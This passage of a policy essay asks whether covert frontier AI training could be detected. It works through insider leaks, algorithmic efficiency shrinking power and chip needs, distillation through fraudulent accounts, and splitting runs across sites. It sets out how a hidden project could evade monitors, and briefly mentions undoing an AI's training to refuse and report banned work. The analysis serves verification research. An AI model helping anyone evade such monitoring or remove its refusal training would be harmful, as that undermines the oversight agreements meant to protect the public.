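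Job advertisements and departures have similar limits. An advertisement can show what skills a developer wants and where, sometimes before there is a building to photograph, but a government can avoid advertising by reassigning people it already employs. Well-known researchers are hard to replace, so their disappearance from conferences and author lists could reveal more. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Stan Norris, the biographer of the project's commander, Leslie Groves, describes how Groves tried to mislead Germany about who was doing atomic research. In 1944 Groves used captured German agents to report that a little of this research was being done by certain people at certain universities, none of whom had any connection with the project. Wellerstein replied that a better-organised Germany might have asked what had happened to Enrico Fermi, the physicist who built the first reactor.

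People remember the cases where somebody guessed correctly, but nobody appears to have measured how reliably any of these signals precedes a large AI project.

### How many people know about an AI project

AI projects involve far fewer people than the Manhattan Project did. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. DeepSeek listed roughly 200 each for V3 and R1, and the V3 list includes data labellers and business staff. Companies define contributors differently, and the lists leave out construction workers, suppliers and most product staff. The leading American developers employ thousands of people, but many of them sell or support products, work that a covert project would not need.

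Wartime records give a rough estimate of how many leaks and espionage cases to expect from a given number of staff. Monthly turnover was about 17%, so the average worker stayed for about six months, and the Manhattan Project's 485,000 workers put in about 240,000 years of work in total. That is one recorded leak for every 160 years of work and one espionage case for every 2,400. The table applies these rates to an AI project that lasts a year.

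| Staff | Expected leaks | Expected espionage cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,254 (Gemini's contributors) | 7.8 | 0.52 |
| 529 (Llama 3's contributors) | 3.3 | 0.22 |
| 287 (GPT-4's contributors) | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| 200 (DeepSeek's list) | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| 50 (hypothetical covert project) | 0.3 | 0.02 |

These numbers are probably too low for AI. A typical Oak Ridge worker had little to reveal, whereas most people on a contributor list know what the model is. The wartime figures also exclude undetected spies. But a small covert project could choose its staff more carefully than an employer hiring thousands of people a month. I put more weight on the proportions than on the totals, because a project with a tenth of the staff gives an outsider roughly a tenth of the chances to detect it, and because Germany missed the Manhattan Project despite 1,500 leaks.

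### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

An engineer can report a banned training run however many chips it uses, whether it takes place in one building or across many small ones, and can also say who ordered it and why. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, but it still rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues think these are among the few methods that governments could use at short notice, because they need no new hardware.

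Baker and colleagues describe a kind of programme in which employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had told inspectors and report anything false. Inspectors would meet them regularly in person, making it harder for an employer to isolate or silence them. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would encourage people to come forward. Interviews could expose staff who did not intend to talk, because a group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. Intelligence agencies could recruit sources or intercept messages without the suspected state's consent.

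Insiders can also expose attempts to defeat other kinds of monitoring. Hiding a data centre from satellites or tampering with chips takes additional staff and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Secrecy also takes staff. The Manhattan Project's security division drew 162 officers and enlisted men from the War Department, recruited many civilians, and ran eleven branch offices.

These methods depend on the loyalty of the people involved and on whether outsiders can reach them. The Soviet bomb project is the clearest example of how they can fail. Wellerstein cites estimates that it used about 600,000 people, more than the Manhattan Project had employed by the end of the war. Prisoners built the plutonium reactor and mined uranium, and according to the review of Holloway's book, very few of the miners went free even after serving their sentences. American officials knew that the Soviet Union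 wanted a bomb, but according to Houghton's study of American atomic intelligence, the consensus put the earliest probable date at 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and the United States found out from radioactive debris that American aircraft collected.

Although the two projects had similar numbers of workers, Soviet agents got into the American one, while American intelligence misjudged the timing of the Soviet one by almost four years. A whistleblower programme would also struggle in a closed country, because regular private contact with employees requires the government's permission. The government could also limit a banned project to a small group whom it vetted and watched closely. Refusing access would be a warning sign, but it would not show inspectors what was happening inside.

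American intelligence did better against Germany, and correctly concluded in 1944 that the Germans would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. In Japan, after the surrender, Robert Furman and other investigators judged sites partly by their size. Furman later said that if someone had shown them a 40,000-square-foot warehouse, they would have "felt pretty safe", because Oak Ridge covered a million square feet. This reasoning was sound in 1945, when nobody could make a bomb with a small plant. But one of the Japanese teams had been trying to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which later made it possible to produce bomb material in a small plant.

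### Fewer people who know

AI could shrink the workforce of a covert project, as centrifuges shrank the enrichment plant. AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers and does part of their research. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved, making every detection method that depends on them less useful. If a project needed 50 informed staff instead of 500, the expected leaks in the table would fall from about three a year to one every three years.

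So far, this effect on secrecy has been forecast but not observed. A company can automate most of its programming and keep its staff, using them to run more experiments or serve more customers. The total headcount of the leading companies is therefore a poor guide to the size of the smallest group that could train a dangerous model, which is what matters for detection.

Automation may also remove one drawback of secrecy. The Army told each worker only what the job required, and many scientists hated this policy. The physicist Leo Szilard later told Congress that it had delayed the work on uranium-235 by eighteen months. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of it. A project that relied on AI agents could give them all the information they needed without adding anyone who might leak it, so it might be able to work quickly and still keep the secret.

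Some people would still be needed to decide to start the project, build and maintain the data centre, and obtain the chips, because those jobs are harder to automate than programming. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require AI systems that do engineering work to be trained to refuse banned work and report it. A violator could skip or undo that training, but at least one person would have to do this and would know about it.

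## DeepSeek-V3 and the 2026 Claude models: more capability from less compute

A covert project with only a few dozen informed staff would still need chips. The number depends on algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each operation. Two disclosures by AI companies suggest that outsiders have tended to underestimate this efficiency. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as the leading American ones, and reported training it on about 2,000 chips. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer operations than outsiders believed.

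### The DeepSeek-V3 run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the first American export rules. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and training it to be a useful assistant, the final stage, took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours is about 57 days on the whole cluster.

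Outsiders can check DeepSeek's claim against the size of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or short piece of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10^24. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The claimed run is therefore about the right size for the released model.

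Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly 12 times as many as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the two models in chip-hours. Meta used 30.84 million, on better chips, for a model that performed about as well as V3 or worse. Part of the gap comes from Meta's choice of a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token, so not all of it reflects five months of progress.

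DeepSeek's cluster drew about 2.7 MW, at 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which is far below the 100 MW at which Epoch AI starts to find sites reliably. The training run took a third of the operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The public learned how small the run was only because DeepSeek published the figures.

### What the $5.6 million left out

The report's best-known number is a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 each, and stated that it excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. At the $25,000 per H100 seen in smuggling cases, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of one of its own R1 reasoning models, and the figure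 doesn't cover the cost of making that model.

Commentators then argued about how many chips the company had in total, and outsiders have never settled the question. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips of that generation, but thought that only around 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s, with weaker H20s making up most of the rest. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

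The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them, about 4%, for one training run, while the others run experiments or serve customers. The smaller number is the better guide to what a project needs only to repeat a known result, while the larger is closer to what it takes to discover the methods and run a business. SemiAnalysis's estimate therefore doesn't imply a larger V3 run, although many people cited it as evidence that DeepSeek had misled the public.

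V3 got little attention outside the field at first. The reaction came a month later, after DeepSeek had released R1 and a free app. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, because investors had assumed that the best models would always need the most chips. Many people in Washington had expected export controls to keep Chinese developers further behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that month that V3 was roughly on trend and should have surprised people less. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* adds that DeepSeek's chief executive named chip bans, not money, as the company's main problem.

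### What Anthropic disclosed

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and suggested that companies use this measure to limit the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

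Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan explained that recent growth in capability had come mainly from rapid improvements in algorithms rather than from more compute. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that outsiders usually overestimated the compute behind Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this would help competitors but thought the issue too important to keep secret.

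Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of training on the forum LessWrong, made one of those overestimates publicly. He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, using the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion that began the day after Anthropic's disclosure, he cut the number of H100s to 25,000. Nesov had worked backwards from prices and likely profit margins, which is about the best an outsider can do. Satellite images of Anthropic's data centres would not have helped, just as images of Stargate Abilene do not reveal the size of a single run there.

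Nesov pointed out that, because of the word "most", the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, had taken more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that Fable 5, released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10^26, and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. Under those guesses, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match its successors. A regime that treats Fable 5's abilities as the danger point would therefore need to detect projects of around 42 MW, or somewhat less with newer chips.

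Kaplan's data also contain evidence of gains that don't come from pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens what worked. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's article, lists three successive Claude Sonnet models with the same pretraining loss whose scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but a developer that already has a pretrained model can improve it a lot without repeating pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage, and anyone can download the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3.

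### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The basic way to measure gains in efficiency is to choose a level of performance and track how many operations it takes to reach it over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, as the standard. By 2019 developers could match it with 44 times fewer operations, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. A 2024 study of language models found a gain of nearly threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

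A fixed standard goes out of date, because after a few years every new model passes the test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 tests of 179 models into one capability scale. Tests of different difficulty overlap, since some models have taken several of them, so a statistical model can place an easy test from 2020 and a hard one from 2025 on the same scale. They then related capability to compute:

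capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises while compute stays the same, the developer has found better methods.

Estimating k requires models that differ in size but not in method, so the estimate uses four sizes from each of three generations of Meta's Llama models. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, would give the same improvement, so the operations needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

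The sixfold figure is very uncertain, because k is in the exponent and the three Llama generations give different estimates. The first two imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The overall range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. For the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

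By this method, better algorithms alone raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, while the leading models improved by 0.55. Algorithms would then account for a little over half of the progress up to late 2025, whereas Kaplan claimed they dominated. This may be because Anthropic is more efficient than its competitors, as McCandlish believes, or because algorithms improved faster in 2026. The compute estimates for earlier closed models may also have been too high, as they were for Claude. If outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, they credited some algorithmic progress to compute, and algorithms improved faster than the sixfold estimate.

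### A 42 MW run that shrinks to 0.65 MW

The footprint needed for a given capability shrinks as hardware and algorithms become more efficient. Pilz and colleagues found that leading AI supercomputers get 1.34 times more performance per watt each year. If algorithms also become six times more efficient each year, the power needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of 6 × 1.34, or about 8, every year. The 90-day run of 10^26 operations needed 42 MW on H100s. Reaching the same capability in 90 days would take 5.2 MW after one year and 0.65 MW after two, about what 540 American homes use.

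The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, so the table uses several rates from the studies above.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Power after one year | Power after two years | Years until the run needs under 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 MW | 23 MW | 13 |
| 3-fold | 10 MW | 2.6 MW | 2.7 |
| 6-fold | 5.2 MW | 0.65 MW | 1.8 |
| 9-fold | 3.5 MW | 0.29 MW | 1.5 |
| 50-fold | 0.6 MW | 0.01 MW | 0.9 |

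Even at the threefold rate, the run's power use would fall below 3 MW in two years. At the central rate, AI would take less than two years to match the fiftyfold electricity saving from replacing diffusion plants with centrifuges. Better chips alone, improving 1.34-fold a year, would take about 13 years.

The developer also needs to buy fewer chips. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, the run needs about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3 used. About 900 H100s could do that in 90 days. At $25,000 each, they would cost about $22 million, compared with $800 million for the original run. Smugglers have probably taken several hundred times as many chips to China as the smaller run would need.

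The table describes the best case for a covert developer, who gets the newest methods and chips as soon as they exist. A developer who had to keep using H100s would need 1.2 MW after two years instead of 0.65. The calculation also covers only training. Some of the recent gains come from models that reason at length before they answer, which by one estimate is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But this reasoning also makes every answer take more compute, so the footprint of a project that wanted to use its model on a large scale would shrink less than the table suggests.

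### Why the largest projects keep growing

The performance effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown described still favours the largest developers. If the compute in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, a leading developer's effective compute grows 24- to 30-fold. A project whose compute stays constant gains only sixfold, so its model gets much better but falls further behind each year. A monitor could use the leader's head start to prepare for each new capability.

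Kaplan's account weakens this reply because it suggests that the leader's runs may not have to grow. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought that as research became more productive, a developer that put no limits on its own progress might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. The leading companies would still build gigawatt sites to serve customers and do research. But a covert project that wanted only to keep up in capability would have to match their research, not their sites.

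### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small developers also seem to get less from new algorithms than the averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had estimated. They trained small models of at most 29 million parameters, changing one component at a time. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, still left the total under a hundredfold.

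Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs, which many language models used before 2017, to Transformers, which nearly all current models use. LSTMs process text one token at a time, while Transformers process many tokens at once. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimated its advantage at about 77-fold for the compute that developers used in 2017, and extended the trend to 352-fold for 2023. A 2022 finding on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data brought a smaller gain that also depended on scale. Together, the two gains made up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. They concluded that developers with large budgets had gained far more from algorithms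 than those with small budgets, whose progress was closer to the rate at which hardware improves.

Leading developers test and adopt new methods at their own scale, while the run in the table gets smaller every year. If part of each gain disappears at smaller scales, the second year's reduction should be smaller than the first year's, and 0.65 MW is too low.

It is hard to tell how much too low the figure is, because the experiments stop far short of the relevant range. Even the 2023 extrapolation is for runs of about 10^22 operations, and the smallest run in the sixfold example is some 200 times larger. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested worked about equally well at every scale. The best evidence about larger runs is DeepSeek-V3, which achieved a very large saving with 3.3 × 10^24 operations. So the effect probably slows the shrinkage of a run this size, but is unlikely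 to stop it soon.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the same effect to estimate whether AI that improves its own algorithms could progress very fast without more chips. He thinks the bias is small because companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In his hypothetical example, a model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations performs as well as one trained on 10^26 operations with last year's methods, a gain of about threefold. Tested at last year's scale, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient. The correction for a covert project should be larger than Davidson's, because he holds compute constant while the covert project's compute falls.

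### The compute that goes into research

Developers discover the methods for a final training run through experiments, many of which fail. DeepSeek's $5.6 million and Anthropic's 10^26 operations both exclude the compute for those experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need large amounts of it to run experiments and to generate training data with other models.

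In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and calculated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. The compute was often small. The team that invented the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, less than a millionth of a training run of 10^26 operations. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations, though testing them sometimes required many chips at once. A rule that limited researchers to eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations.

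These are lower bounds on the compute that researchers used, because Barnett could count only what the papers reported. That leaves out most failed experiments and all the work at companies that don't publish. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical one will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Those would draw around 1.3 MW, which is still hard to see from outside, but a developer that wanted to find dozens of successful ideas would need much more than that.

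A shortage of research compute would slow a project less if more or better researchers could make up for it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, a project with the same researchers as a leading company but a tenth of its research compute would progress about 35% as fast. If it also had a tenth of the labour, it would progress a tenth as fast. AI agents can supply the labour, so compute becomes the scarcer input. Tadepalli applies the model to the evaluation group METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed 80% of the company's recent speed-up to AI doing research. Tadepalli thinks that Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute, which would bring AI's share below half, and favours rules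 that limit research compute.

So the footprint of a company that invents its own methods stays large, and the compute needed for discovery supports the idea that big projects are easier to detect. It helps much less in detecting a project that copies. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five. The rest came from other people's published work, which a covert project can also read without using any chips.

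The leading companies now publish much less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. A covert project would therefore have to rediscover some recent methods, steal them, or wait until someone publishes them, which would give monitors more time. An agreement that requires developers to share their methods would reduce this advantage. In the discussion that Nesov joined, backslashN raised this objection to a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithms because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters than the plan assumes could use the algorithms, publishing them would help the projects that monitors miss.

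Research compute would also be hard to police from outside, since an experiment and a customer's query can run on the same chips in the same building. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and let independent evaluators in to check the figures, but a covert project would do neither.

### Distillation and the teacher's records

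A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means sending questions to a stronger model, collecting its answers and training a weaker model on them. The weaker model gets some of the benefit of the compute that went into the stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because counting only the compute of the final run would have made the algorithms look better than they were.

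A project that uses distillation may need only a small cluster, but it has to send questions to a stronger model, and the company that runs that model keeps records of accounts, payments and queries. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could reach. Seeing the pattern requires comparing thousands of accounts, and only the provider can do that.

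Three American security agencies made a broader accusation in September 2026, naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as having distilled American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. The second view fits DeepSeek-V3 better, since much of its compute saving came from design choices that DeepSeek described openly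 and other developers could test.

Query records can reveal a project that satellites would miss, and sometimes who is behind it. But they help only if the company that owns the stronger model checks them for such projects and is willing to report what it finds. When DeepSeek trained V3 on outputs from R1, it held the query records itself. A developer that distils a downloaded model on its own chips sends no queries to another company.

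## Training one model across many sites

Developers normally train a model in one place, so a 90-day run of 10^26 operations on H100s needs a site that can supply about 42 MW. If a developer could divide the run among ten sites, each would draw around 4 MW and look like any small data centre from outside. Since 2023, researchers have removed much of the technical obstacle to this approach, called distributed training. Splitting a run makes each building smaller but adds buildings, staff, leases and network traffic, any of which could reveal the project.

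### Why training normally needs one place

To pretrain a model, thousands of chips each take part of a batch of text and calculate gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters that would help it predict that text better. The chips average their gradients, apply the result to every copy of the model and start on the next batch. Each cycle is called a step. Chips may update one another several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

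A full set of gradients is as large as the model, so for a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, it is 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes 160 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is fast for a company's internet link. If the chips need 10 seconds to calculate each step, they would be idle for 160 of every 170 seconds, and a 90-day run would take more than four years. Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years.

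Distance matters much less than the amount of data. A signal crosses 4,800 km of optical fibre in 24 milliseconds.

### Training alone, then exchanging updates

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which makes the sites exchange data much less often. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
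2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site works out how far its copy has moved from the starting point, and the sites average these changes.
4. The sites apply the average to the shared model and begin the next round.

For M sites that each train for H steps, the quantity they exchange is:

average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (shared parameters − that site's parameters after H steps)

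Douillard and colleagues treated the average change in the sites' copies of the model as a gradient and added momentum, so that changes in a consistent direction build up from round to round. This produced much better models than having the sites adopt the average of their copies.

In the example, 100 steps take 1,000 seconds, so adding one 160-second exchange every 100 steps lengthens the run by 16%. The table shows what happens if the sites also send each number in fewer bits or exchange data less often. It assumes that each site sends and receives one full set of changes at the same time.

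| Exchange | Data per exchange | Transfer at 10 Gbit/s | Calculation between exchanges | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per number | 200 GB | 160 s | 10 s | 1,600% |
| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 200 GB | 160 s | 1,000 s | 16% |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 50 GB | 40 s | 1,000 s | 4% |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 50 GB | 40 s | 5,000 s | 0.8% |

DeepMind published an improved version, Streaming DiLoCo, in January 2025. The sites send the model in pieces, one after another, and keep training while the data is in transit. They also compress each number they send to four bits. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 398* that together, these changes cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with little loss of quality. DeepMind trained models of up to 4 billion parameters this way, but only simulated the training speed at 100 billion.

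Saving bandwidth this way takes more compute. The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them produces a somewhat worse model than training one on all the data. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so matching the original quality takes 1.5 times as many operations. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, ten sites need about 1.6 times as many operations and 10,000 sites six times as many. At that rate, a 10^26-operation run split across ten sites would need about 50,000 H100s instead of 32,000.

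Later DeepMind experiments found a smaller penalty. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), models trained by eight separate groups of chips matched conventionally trained ones at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. These models are all far smaller than the leading ones, so nobody outside the large companies knows what the penalty would be at 10^26 operations.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

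The American startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet in late 2024. It used up to 14 machines in different places, each with eight H100s. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for about eight. The model was weak for its size. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, while Meta's smaller Llama 2 7B scored 41.7%.

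In 2025, INTELLECT-2 applied reinforcement learning to an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and a smaller group used them to update the model. This suits scattered chips better than pretraining does, because most of the work is generating text and a machine can keep working with a slightly outdated copy of the model. However, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its larger INTELLECT-3.

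Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, appears to be the largest completed training run over the internet on public record. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how strangers together trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain, a public shared ledger, recorded and rewarded contributions. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with up to 20 in any one round. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, sending only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, at two bits each. Each participant added the unsent changes to its next update.

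| Run | Date | Parameters | Chips | Sites | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | Up to 14 | 82% of time spent calculating |
| Nvidia test | May 2025 | 340 billion | 3,072 | 2 | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | At least 160 B200s at full strength | Up to 20 at once | 94.5% of time spent calculating |
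| DeepMind test | April 2026 | 12 billion | Google's own chips | 4 US regions | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |

Covenant-72B's participants took 70 seconds to synchronise each round, even though the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues attribute this to the compression, and report connection speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those speeds look too low, because each participant had to download about 37 GB of updates from up to 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. It would take 75 seconds at 500 megabytes per second, so participants probably needed about 4 gigabits per second, which many data centres have but few homes do.

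Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as many tokens. The method produced a respectable model, but only by the standards of 2023. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 took and about 200 times less than 10^26.

### How far internet training could grow

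Since 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the largest conventional runs, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025 the largest conventional runs still used about 1,000 times as much compute, and Epoch AI calculated that internet runs would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. It expected bandwidth to be a smaller obstacle than gathering the chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A network with about $30 billion invested in it, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concluded that internet training at the scale of the leading models was technically feasible but unlikely this decade.

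Growth in multi-site training runs may already have slowed. Training Covenant-72B took about eight times as many operations as training INTELLECT-1, which finished roughly 15 months earlier. That is growth of around fivefold a year, no faster than Epoch AI's figure for the largest conventional runs. According to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, the team behind Covenant-72B left the project during a dispute over how the network was run, but the network still planned a trillion-parameter run.

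A project with a fixed capability target could need much less compute. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take only about six times as many operations as Covenant-72B did. A covert developer would also own or control its machines, so it would not have to attract volunteers.

### Companies that link huge campuses

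*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a governance paper, distinguishes community training over the internet from training that large companies spread across their own clusters. The companies do this mainly to get enough electricity. Few places can supply 5 GW to one customer, and in the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

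Epoch AI estimated what a company would need to divide a 10 GW training run among 23 sites beside existing gas power stations, from Illinois to Georgia. The sites would synchronise at every step, about every five seconds. To keep the delay under 5%, neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Laying 4,800 km of fibre and installing the switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The extra engineering and permits are bigger drawbacks, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need more than several gigawatts.

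Some companies already train a single model across several buildings or sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. According to SemiAnalysis, Google is also using high-capacity fibre to connect three sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha, about 15 miles from one another, and a fourth about 50 miles away. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart with little loss of speed. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that by November 2026 power and cooling limits were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect the data centres.

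Splitting a project across many sites does not make it hard to see. The smallest site in Epoch AI's 23-site plan would draw 300 MW, as much as two of the buildings at Stargate Abilene and three times the size at which Epoch AI finds sites reliably. Digging trenches for thousands of kilometres of new fibre would also require permits and construction work that a monitor could look for. A monitor would have more sites to watch and would need to know that they belong to one run, but it would probably know about each of them.

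Companies have ordinary reasons to spread their training, so monitors can't treat a run on several sites as suspicious in itself. Reliability is another such reason. In DeepMind's simulation of 1.2 million chips, each interrupted once a year on average, conventional training spent only 58% of its time on useful work. Training divided among eight groups of chips that did not wait for one another spent 88%. Companies will therefore keep improving these methods, and publishing some of them, whatever governments decide about monitoring.

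### Does splitting hide a project?

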